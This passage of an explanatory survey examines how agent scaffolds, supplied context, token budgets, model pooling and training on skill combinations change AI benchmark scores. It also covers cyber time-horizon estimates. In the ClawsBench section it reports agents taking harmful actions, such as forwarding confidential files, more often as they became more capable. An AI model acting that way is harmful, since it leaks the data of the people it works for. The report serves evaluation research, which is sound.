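The run records suggest an explanation. On its own, compression cut Qwen's average run from 104 steps to 62 and more than halved the text the model read, probably because the model lost track of requirements it still needed. In the full scaffold, with compression still on, runs averaged 134 steps and the model read 16% more text than in mini-SWE-agent. One likely reason compression no longer shortened the runs is that each subagent works in a fresh record and returns only a report, which leaves less for the scaffold to compress in the main record.

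A developer who tested each part of the scaffold separately would have dropped compression. That might still be the right choice, since Hu and colleagues didn't run the full scaffold without it. But testing compression separately can't show whether to drop it, because it behaves differently when combined with the other parts.

Two tasks show how the full scaffold changed the same model's work. To rebuild jq, a program for processing structured data, Qwen in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times to see what it did, used up its budget on details, and passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On calcurse, a calendar program, Qwen in mini-SWE-agent explored too little. It ran the original only three times before it started writing, and passed 62%. In NanoHarness it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%.

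The paper gives no margins of error, so the small gains from planning could be noise. The larger effects are more credible because they have the same sign and similar size in both models. NanoHarness also achieved about four-fifths of the gain from using Claude Code, which scored 52.33 with Qwen and 52.76 with DeepSeek. A few parts therefore seem to account for most of the gain from a commercial scaffold, at least on this benchmark.

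### Cost and rankings across many benchmarks

Both of these experiments used one or two kinds of task for their main results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a scaffold built for the task with a general one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On a web navigation benchmark, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct.

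Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), analysed a later version of this leaderboard with 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a change of scaffold could save as much as two years of such progress. However, the comparison uses the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy with each scaffold, which may involve different models. Some specialised scaffolds also raised accuracy only by using far more tokens.

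Gundlach and colleagues used Kendall's tau ($\tau$) to measure how much the ranking of models changed between scaffolds. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is $(1+\tau)/2$. On GAIA, $\tau$ was 0.17, so a pair kept its order only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in the benchmark's own scaffold tended to do worse in Claude Code. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking stayed largely the same.

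In the same study, price and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold's identity explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model's identity did.

That result is better read as showing what else affects scores at a given price than as showing whether the scaffold matters more than the model. Expensive models are usually stronger, so accounting for price first removes part of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also appeared on only one benchmark, and the main comparison was with a single general scaffold that makes the model take every action by writing Python code. A better general scaffold would have shrunk many of the differences. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks.

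Faults also contribute to differences in scores. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to read the logs and found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. One scaffold for a customer-service benchmark contained actual test examples in its instructions, so the team discarded its results. On another benchmark, the task required a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, while the scaffold required an answer and a separate field set to "false". Given these conflicting instructions, models sometimes returned their reason for abstaining as the answer, which lowered their scores. Such differences are real for anyone who uses the faulty software, but they don't show how much better scaffold design helps.

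### Supplying information the model lacks

The largest effects come from written context, which is simpler than a control loop. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services, and wrote 44 office tasks for them. They then varied two pieces of context, "skills" files that explain each service's commands and a one-page "meta prompt" of ten general rules. Five of the rules cover safety and five cover execution, including one to process every item and not only the first few.

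In OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with many models, six models completed between 0% and 8% of the ordinary tasks without the context files and between 39% and 63% with them. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 63%. Without the files, agents invented commands that did not exist, and between 39% and 65% of their runs ended within three steps. A score of zero here resulted from the lack of a manual and was almost no evidence of whether the model could do office work.

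The gains from the two additions overlapped heavily for stronger models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, either addition alone brought the success rate to about 55–60%, and the second added little. Adding both separate gains to the starting score would give 109% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 116% for Sonnet, but the actual rates were 58% and 56%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the gains did roughly add up. How the parts of a scaffold combine can depend on the model, so it is risky to assume that a result from a cheap model will hold for an expensive one.

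The choice of scaffold mattered mainly when this context was absent. Without it, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex but 1% in OpenClaw, probably because Codex comes with its own descriptions of tools. With the full context, scores in the developer's own scaffold and in OpenClaw were within six points of each other in all four such comparisons.

Harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential files, rose along with success. In 24 tasks that tested for them, the rate in OpenClaw went from 0–4% without context to 7–23% with it. Without context, the agents had been safe mostly because they could do so little. The scaffold also affected when a model refused. GPT-5.4 gave up on 39 runs in OpenClaw after the imitation service displayed a warning that authentication was disabled, but it carried on in Codex despite the same warning.

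Some of the rise in success would not carry over to new work, because Li and colleagues refined the context on the same tasks they used to measure it. They derived the ten rules from 1,200 earlier runs. There were also only 20 ordinary tasks, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 63% runs from 42% to 82%. Even 42% is far above zero, though, and a company deploying an agent would normally tell it which commands its software accepts.

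### Do better models make scaffolds unimportant?

A good enough model could do many of a scaffold's jobs itself, such as making a plan, checking the result or noticing that an approach has failed. On this view, scaffolds affect scores because models are weak, and the effect will fade as models improve.

Results from coding benchmarks support the view that the scaffold matters less as models get stronger. Hu and colleagues compared entries on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that used the same model. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, was associated with a gain of 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. For another scaffold, SWE-agent, the gain fell from 9.6 points to 4.1. They also ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The advantage of OpenCode, a full coding product, over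 mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored nearly the same with both scaffolds (34.3% and 33.7%).

The Qwen trend is weak evidence on its own. With 300 tasks and a score near 34%, chance could separate two runs by up to seven or eight points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that only the largest gap between its scaffolds was distinguishable from zero, but it reports that each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models tested. For example, agents in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out.

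Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which describes the repaired set of 642 tasks that Scale released in September. They ran three models with public weights in three scaffolds. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of all tasks solved, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest in brackets.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
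| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

The two stronger models' scores varied by less than two points across scaffolds. Across all the runs, the task accounted for 32% of the variation between success and failure, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The model therefore accounted for about nine times as much variation as the scaffold when all three scaffolds were competent. These shares aren't comparable with the finding from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which concerns average scores after accounting for price. The scaffold mainly changed token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

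Part of this stability comes from the ceiling, since a model that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most four points. One way to allow for this is to compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of tasks solved. A scaffold that always adds 1 to the log-odds would lift a model from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. The same benefit therefore adds more percentage points in the middle of the scale than at either end.

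In log-odds, Kimi K3's rise from 96.0% in Pi to 97.7% in OpenCode is a gain of 0.57, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 13.6-point gain from OpenHands. Kimi K3 failed only about 11 fewer tasks in OpenCode, but that cut its failures by more than 40%. On SWE-bench Verified, the log-odds gain from OpenHands fell from 0.57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.25 for Claude 4 Sonnet, so the ceiling on scores can't fully explain why the benefit shrank.

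Starace's results are evidence against the fading view. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With faulty attempts excluded, the gaps among the Claude models at Level 1 shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the statistical test over both levels rejected the prediction.

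The rejection is less decisive than it sounds, because the large gaps for Sonnet and Opus are between ReAct and the other two scaffolds, which had different tools from ReAct. On Level 2, the two scaffolds with identical tools differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, which is the pattern Starace originally predicted. The strong models seem to have scored about as well with either way of organising the work, but to have done worse with a worse set of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a leading model, is an exception, with a difference of 11 points between the same two scaffolds.

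Open-ended programming tasks provide better evidence. On ProgramBench, OpenCode helped weaker Qwen and DeepSeek models no more than strong ones, and only the newest model in each family consistently did better with it. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 tasks in which an agent has to work out how to use an existing codebase for a new purpose. There the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. The samples were small (70 tasks from ProgramBench), but the newest models also gained a good deal in the later runs on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 9.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.6, although neither model was near the maximum score or had been built for Claude Code.

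These findings fit together if a scaffold's value depends on how hard the task is for the model. When a task is far too hard, the model can't make use of extra tools or subagents. When it is easy, a bare command line is enough. The scaffold matters most in between, and as models improve, that middle range shifts towards harder tasks. Repairing a known bug follows a fairly fixed routine that developers have trained models on for years, so it has become easy for the best models, while writing a whole program from scratch has not. Repeated tests on one benchmark will therefore show the scaffold's effect shrinking as models improve, while tests that move on to harder benchmarks will continue to show an effect.

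A scaffold's effect also depends on what it supplies. Better models can take over planning and checking, and the small differences for Sonnet and Opus between Starace's two planning scaffolds suggest that some already have. But they can't guess the commands of software they have never seen or search the web without a connection, so effects like those in ClawsBench should last longer. Scaffolds may also continue to matter for a commercial reason. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) notes that the makers of both products explicitly optimised them for their own models. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that developers could go further and train each new model inside the company's own scaffold, which would leave it at a disadvantage in anyone else's.

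The explanation from distance is still partly an after-the-fact interpretation, because the easy and hard benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. A direct test would run the same scaffolds, with the same tools, on several generations of models, and compare each generation on tasks it solves about half the time in the plainest scaffold. If the score gaps between scaffolds still shrank from one generation to the next, newer models would indeed depend less on the scaffold.

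## How much more can a model do with a larger computing budget?

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens and stop a run at a fixed limit, which can hide an ability almost completely. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts to build something in a simulator, often because it used up the budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it succeeded in 32 of 62. The larger budget also cut the energy used per solved task at least eightfold, because a much smaller share of runs failed.

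### One long attempt or many separate ones

An agent can spend its budget on one long attempt, which gives it time to explore and to fix its mistakes, or on many shorter attempts that each start afresh. If separate attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Reaching 95% takes 29 attempts.

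The formula applies to a single task, so it can give the wrong result for a benchmark average. A model that scores 10% might have a 10% chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts raise the score to 65%. But it might solve a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never, in which case the score stays at 10% after ten attempts.

If a model gets a task right 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including a right answer, but this is useful only if someone can recognise it. A user who picks one of the ten answers at random is still right only 10% of the time. A majority vote also fails if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Software tests or a proof checker can identify the right answer, but many tasks have neither.

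METR (2026), a research non-profit, cites a 2024 experiment by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic way to check answers, choosing among them by majority vote or with a learned scoring model stopped improving results after several hundred attempts. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The project page for its benchmark, General AgentBench, reports that extra attempts brought limited practical gains because agents could not reliably pick out their own correct answers.

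### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The broadest measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the results, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the experiments in detail.

The team ran six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same simple ReAct scaffold for each. Each model ran ten times on every task. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was correct. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The team also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

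The team used these runs to draw capability curves, which show how the score rises with the number of tokens used. For tasks with a right answer, the curve's height at $t$ tokens is the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by then. If the curve is still rising at the budget limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could score with a larger budget.

According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the gain was about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. Around 8% of the hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost only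 about $10.

The table gives McFadyen and colleagues' averages across the six models. The fourth column shows how many points the larger budget added over the usual one, or over the top of the range where published budgets vary. The last two columns compare one run with the whole budget to ten runs with a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain beyond typical budget | One long run, % | Ten short runs, % |
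|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

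The gain of about 25% on software tasks is therefore large only compared with published tests that had smaller token budgets. An evaluator who already allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro would learn almost nothing from doubling the budget, at least in this scaffold. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less reliable than it looks, because the team used only 12 problems and the gain amounts to between one and two of them.

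On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large added 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. That seems plausible, though McFadyen and colleagues say a mismatch with the scaffold or the limits of the grading could also be the cause.

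Ten short runs seem to raise the pass rate on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, but part of that gain is probably luck in the grading. For this comparison, an answer passed if another language model, acting as the judge, gave it at least 0.38 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Compared with two stronger models, the judge scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They would in an average, but here only one of the ten answers has to pass, so one score that is too high can turn a failure into a pass, while one that is too low makes no difference if another answer passes. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the judge there accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

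Newer models gained more from long runs. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones were still improving at larger budgets. Three of the newest solved more problems in one long run than in ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the progress between generations mainly to solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less to lower token use.

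Two features of the method probably make the curves steeper than a user would experience. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent had no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The team also took the small-budget scores from the early part of long runs. METR points out that people plan differently when they expect to work for a day than when they expect to work for a week, so an agent told that its budget is small might do better than these curves show.

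### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task duration at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The duration is how long a human expert needs for the task, which may be very different from how long the agent takes.

To estimate it, evaluators run a model on many tasks with known human times $t$ and fit a curve of the form

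$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}.$$

The 80% horizon is the $t$ at which this equals 0.8. At that point the odds of success are 4 to 1, so $h_{80} = e^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the model should succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's tests.

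Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted AISI's estimate of the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Lyptus Research found a similar effect at 50% reliability. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

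Horizons depend so heavily on the budget because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The tokens required grew roughly as $t^{0.7}$ to $t^{1.0}$, where $t$ is the length of the task. Suppose a one-hour task takes at least a million tokens and the requirement grows in proportion to $t$. A cap of 2.5 million tokens then leaves shorter tasks unaffected but makes every task longer than two and a half hours impossible, however able the model is. These tasks count as failures, so the fitted curve gives a shorter horizon. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

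A budget 20 times as large extended the horizon only sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon should have grown by a factor of between 20 (for an exponent of 1) and about 70 (for 0.7). Either the models' ability becomes the main limit at larger budgets, or the tests are too short to show the full gain.

The direction of the change is well supported, but the 14-hour horizon could be far off. It is an extrapolation, because the longest hacking task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier kept the 2.5-million cap partly because the newest models succeeded so often without it that their horizons became impossible to calculate.

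The budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons appeared to double every four months at the smaller budget, they would appear to double every two and a half months at the larger one. The steeper slope means newer models gained proportionally more from the extra tokens. If every model's horizon had grown by the same factor, the trend line would have moved up without becoming steeper.

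### When a longer run stops paying

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) asked at what point an agent would do better to start again. They used open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, where software scores every attempt, so picking the best one is easy.

They measured progress in Elo points, a rating scale best known from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning. Progress on this scale can be compared with the gain from making more independent attempts. Suppose one team makes $n$ independent attempts, another makes $m$, and each keeps its best. Each of the $n+m$ attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds are $n$ to $m$ and the first team's lead is $400\log_{10}(n/m)$. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points, whatever the task.

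Liu and colleagues ran four commercial coding agents on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens per run. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a rate at which continuing a run improved results more than starting new ones. All four had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, Kimi K2.7 fell below it at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting a budget of 100 million into three runs. Three runs beat a single long one by 264 points, or about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short ones by 355 points.

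Agents' improvement may slow because they commit early to one approach and then only refine it. Human experts in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days instead improved at an increasing rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, however, because Liu and colleagues selected contestants by their final ranking, which favours people who improved late.

Extra tokens also do little when the agent never finds the right approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents that train other models. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which could be due to chance. A large budget also doesn't necessarily make up for a weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

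### Pooling many models and many runs

A user can also spread a budget over different models, which often succeed on different questions. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the most anyone could gain this way. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and compared the results with those of the best single model on each benchmark.

The first estimate assumes that a perfect selector sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. But nobody knows these probabilities, and luck inflates the best record over ten tries, just as it inflates the best result from many scaffolds. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the one with the best record would still get about 79% of its ten tries right on average.

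Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how the estimate fell as they used more tries per model, then extending the curve to an unlimited number of tries. They checked the result against a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each AI model's strengths. The correction lowered average accuracy from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on one programming benchmark it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The correction is uncertain because the bias follows a simple formula only from about 50 tries, and the team had ten.

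The other estimates in the table assume that a perfect judge, which costs nothing, picks out a correct answer whenever any model produces one.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy, % | Average cost | Average cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4 | $0.17 | – |
| Best model for each question | 88.8 | $0.08 | 54% |
| One try from each model, perfect judge | 91.7 | $0.93 | 66% |
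| Ten tries from each model, perfect judge | 95.2 | $9.34 | 82% |

The paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is misleading. The 82% is a reduction in errors, while average accuracy rose by 12.8 points. It is also an average of 16 percentages, in which a rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on an easy programming test counts as a 100% reduction. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a cut of 73%. The abstract describes the comparison as matched in cost, but that is true only of the 54% figure. The 82% reduction cost about 55 times as much as running the best single model.

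Lucky guesses inflate the figure further. GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, has four options per question, so at least one of 21 independent random guesses would be right 99.8% of the time. A perfect score from combining one try from each model therefore isn't evidence of scientific knowledge. AISI removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

No real user could build either arrangement. Choosing the best model for each question requires running all the models and marking their answers, and a perfect judge must already know what a correct answer is. A program that predicts the best model from the question alone would capture part of the 54%, but Fowler and colleagues did not measure how much. A programmer with a thorough set of tests has something fairly close to a perfect judge and could get much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Someone asking for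 medical advice usually has no such check, so the extra answers add little to what the model can reliably do for them.

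## When do known skills combine into new abilities?

An evaluator who lists 100 skills can check each with one test. The same skills form 4,950 pairs and 3,921,225 groups of four, or more than 94 million sequences of four if the order matters. Nobody can test all of these, so evaluators have to test single skills and a small sample of combinations, then infer from the results how a model would handle the rest.

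Composition means using two or more known skills together on a task that no single one of them can solve. A scaffold can combine the skills, as in the route-finding example, but a model may also combine them unaided. Researchers disagree about how readily models do this.

### A theory of combined skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal argued in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) that the ability to combine skills should improve almost automatically as models grow. They represent language as a network that links each piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. A passage might require simple arithmetic, a grasp of metaphor and some idea of how people react to insults.

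The theory assumes that the skills needed to understand each piece of text are drawn at random, and that quiz questions can measure whether a model has understood the text. It also assumes that the error rate on those questions follows the model's excess loss, which is how much worse the model predicts text than an ideal predictor would. Excess loss falls predictably as models grow. It roughly halves when the number of weights and the amount of training text both increase tenfold, according to DeepMind's 2022 estimates for its Chinchilla model.

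If a model misunderstands a piece of text with probability $\delta$, it misunderstands at least one of $k$ pieces with probability at most $k\delta$. Halving $\delta$ therefore allows $k$ to double without raising this upper bound. Arora and Goyal concluded that a model large enough to halve $\delta$ should handle groups of $2k$ skills about as well as the smaller one handled groups of $k$. Since the number of groups grows much faster than any collection of training text, the larger model must be competent at many combinations it has never seen.

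The result depends heavily on the assumption that skills are mixed at random, which prevents errors from concentrating in particular skills. Real text is less evenly mixed and combines law with history far more often than law with knitting. The calculation also counts a combination as handled whenever the model handles every part, so it leaves out any difficulty in joining the parts.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, built the Skill-Mix benchmark to test directly whether models can combine skills. The evaluator picks $k$ skills at random from a list of about 100, adds a topic, and asks for a short text that shows all of them. A strong language model then grades whether each skill is present, as *Skill Neologisms* (2026) explains. With five skills and 100 possible topics, there are more than seven billion possible requests, so the training data can contain answers to only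 a small share of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well at $k=5$, which Yu and colleagues took as evidence that it was combining skills in new ways. They also found that models differed widely in ways that leaderboard rankings did not reflect.

Skill-Mix is a fairly easy test, because a writer can often show each skill in a separate clause. Most of the later studies use tasks in which each step uses the result of the one before, so an early mistake makes the final answer wrong.

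### Learning from small combinations

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, studies functions that transform strings of letters. If $f$ reverses a word and $g$ doubles each letter, then $g(f(\text{cat}))$ is "ttaacc". The team first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

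After this training, the model could work out combinations of functions it had not seen, including chains of more than two. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training on worked examples from the same data had none of these effects. The published data for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* include training sets for one and two nested functions and a test set for eight.

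Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, tried a similar idea on ordinary mathematics problems. They joined two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first, so a model has to solve the first before it can solve the second. In their example, the answer to the first problem is 7, labelled $X$. They replaced the number 1 in the second problem with $Y$ and added the statement that $Y$ is 6 less than $X$.

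They trained Qwen models on either the original problems or joined pairs, then tested the models on chains of three problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size (weights) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Training on pairs also raised the average score on six standard benchmarks by 3.3 to 10.5 points. Two control experiments with the 4-billion-weight model suggest that the gain comes from the dependence between the problems. Training on 12,000 joined pairs gave an average of 30.3%, compared with 28.1% for the original problems. When Xu and colleagues placed the same pairs one after the other without linking them, the average fell to 24.8%. When they kept the link but gave the model the intermediate value, the average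 was 28.0%.

The puzzle game Countdown allows a stricter test, because researchers can describe the structure of each solution exactly. The player combines several given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 through $2\times2\times3+4$. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained small Qwen models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models then found a solution within 32 attempts for 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number ones.

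Longer puzzles might only require more repetitions of a known procedure, so Park and colleagues also removed one pattern, $A/B+C$, and all its four-number extensions from the training data. The model learned to use these patterns anyway, first the short one and then the longer ones. Before training, it could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so it seems to have learned when to use a pattern.

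The shape of the solution affected how reliably the models produced it. For four-number puzzles with division as the last operation, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when its solution split the numbers evenly, as in $(A+B)/(C+D)$. It was right 77% of the time when the complicated part came first, and 61% when it came last, as in $A/(B-C/D)$. A model writes from left to right, so in the last case it has to write "$A$ divided by" before it has worked out the rest. A list of the operations a model knows would not reveal this difference.

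### Parts without the whole

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, found much less transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on problems that needed both. Scores on the individual skills often rose sharply, in one geometry skill from 13% to more than 80%. But on the combined problems, most gains were six points or less, and some were zero.

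Some of these combined problems require more than the two skills. In one, the model must find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$ after training on common divisors of whole numbers and on finding the real roots of polynomials. The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots, so a model that looks for shared real roots will not find it. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that cannot be solved by applying one skill after the other. Their result is therefore good evidence about combinations that need a new idea, but weaker evidence about simple chains of skills. Two closely related pairs of skills did produce gains of 7.5 and 15 points, which shrank when the team swapped either skill for a similar one.

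Models can also fail at simple chains of skills, even when they have learned each step. In an experiment from *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned each part of converting a chess position from a compact notation to a drawn board and back. On the full task, 97.5% of its answers had the right format but only 0.3% were correct. A model may also not identify which skills a task needs. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) stresses that a model must recognise that a task combines skills and match each skill to the right step.

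*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports the most extreme failures. In this paper, a skill is a block of 20 learned vectors, placed in front of the input, that makes a model with fixed weights perform one operation. One block shifts a row of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which would turn that result into 66747328. Both work well alone. When the researchers placed two such blocks in front of one input, average accuracy was at most 7.6% for each of the seven models they tested. When they called the model twice, using one block each time and passing on the intermediate result, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

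The comparison isn't quite fair, since two calls use more computation and let the model write down the intermediate result. But the team also found that two blocks with equally good scores can behave very differently in combination. They trained some blocks next to a fixed partner, and the pairs' median accuracy was 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. Then they replaced the partner with a separately trained block for the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, yet the pairs' median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

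*Skill Neologisms* reported that separately learned blocks combine. *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated the procedure and found accuracy of 12.5–13.6% with the blocks in one order and 44.0–89.8% in the other, so an average over both orders hides a consistent failure in one of them. Most agents store their skills as written instructions, which seem to combine better. On 18 pairs of edits to different fields of a record, the largest model came within ten points of its two-call accuracy on 16 pairs with written instructions, but failed on all 18 with learned blocks.

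### What the model practised

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in training. The models in the studies by Yuan, Xu and Park all practised on combinations, and what they learned carried over to longer or unfamiliar ones. The models in *OMEGA* and the chess experiment practised only the parts.

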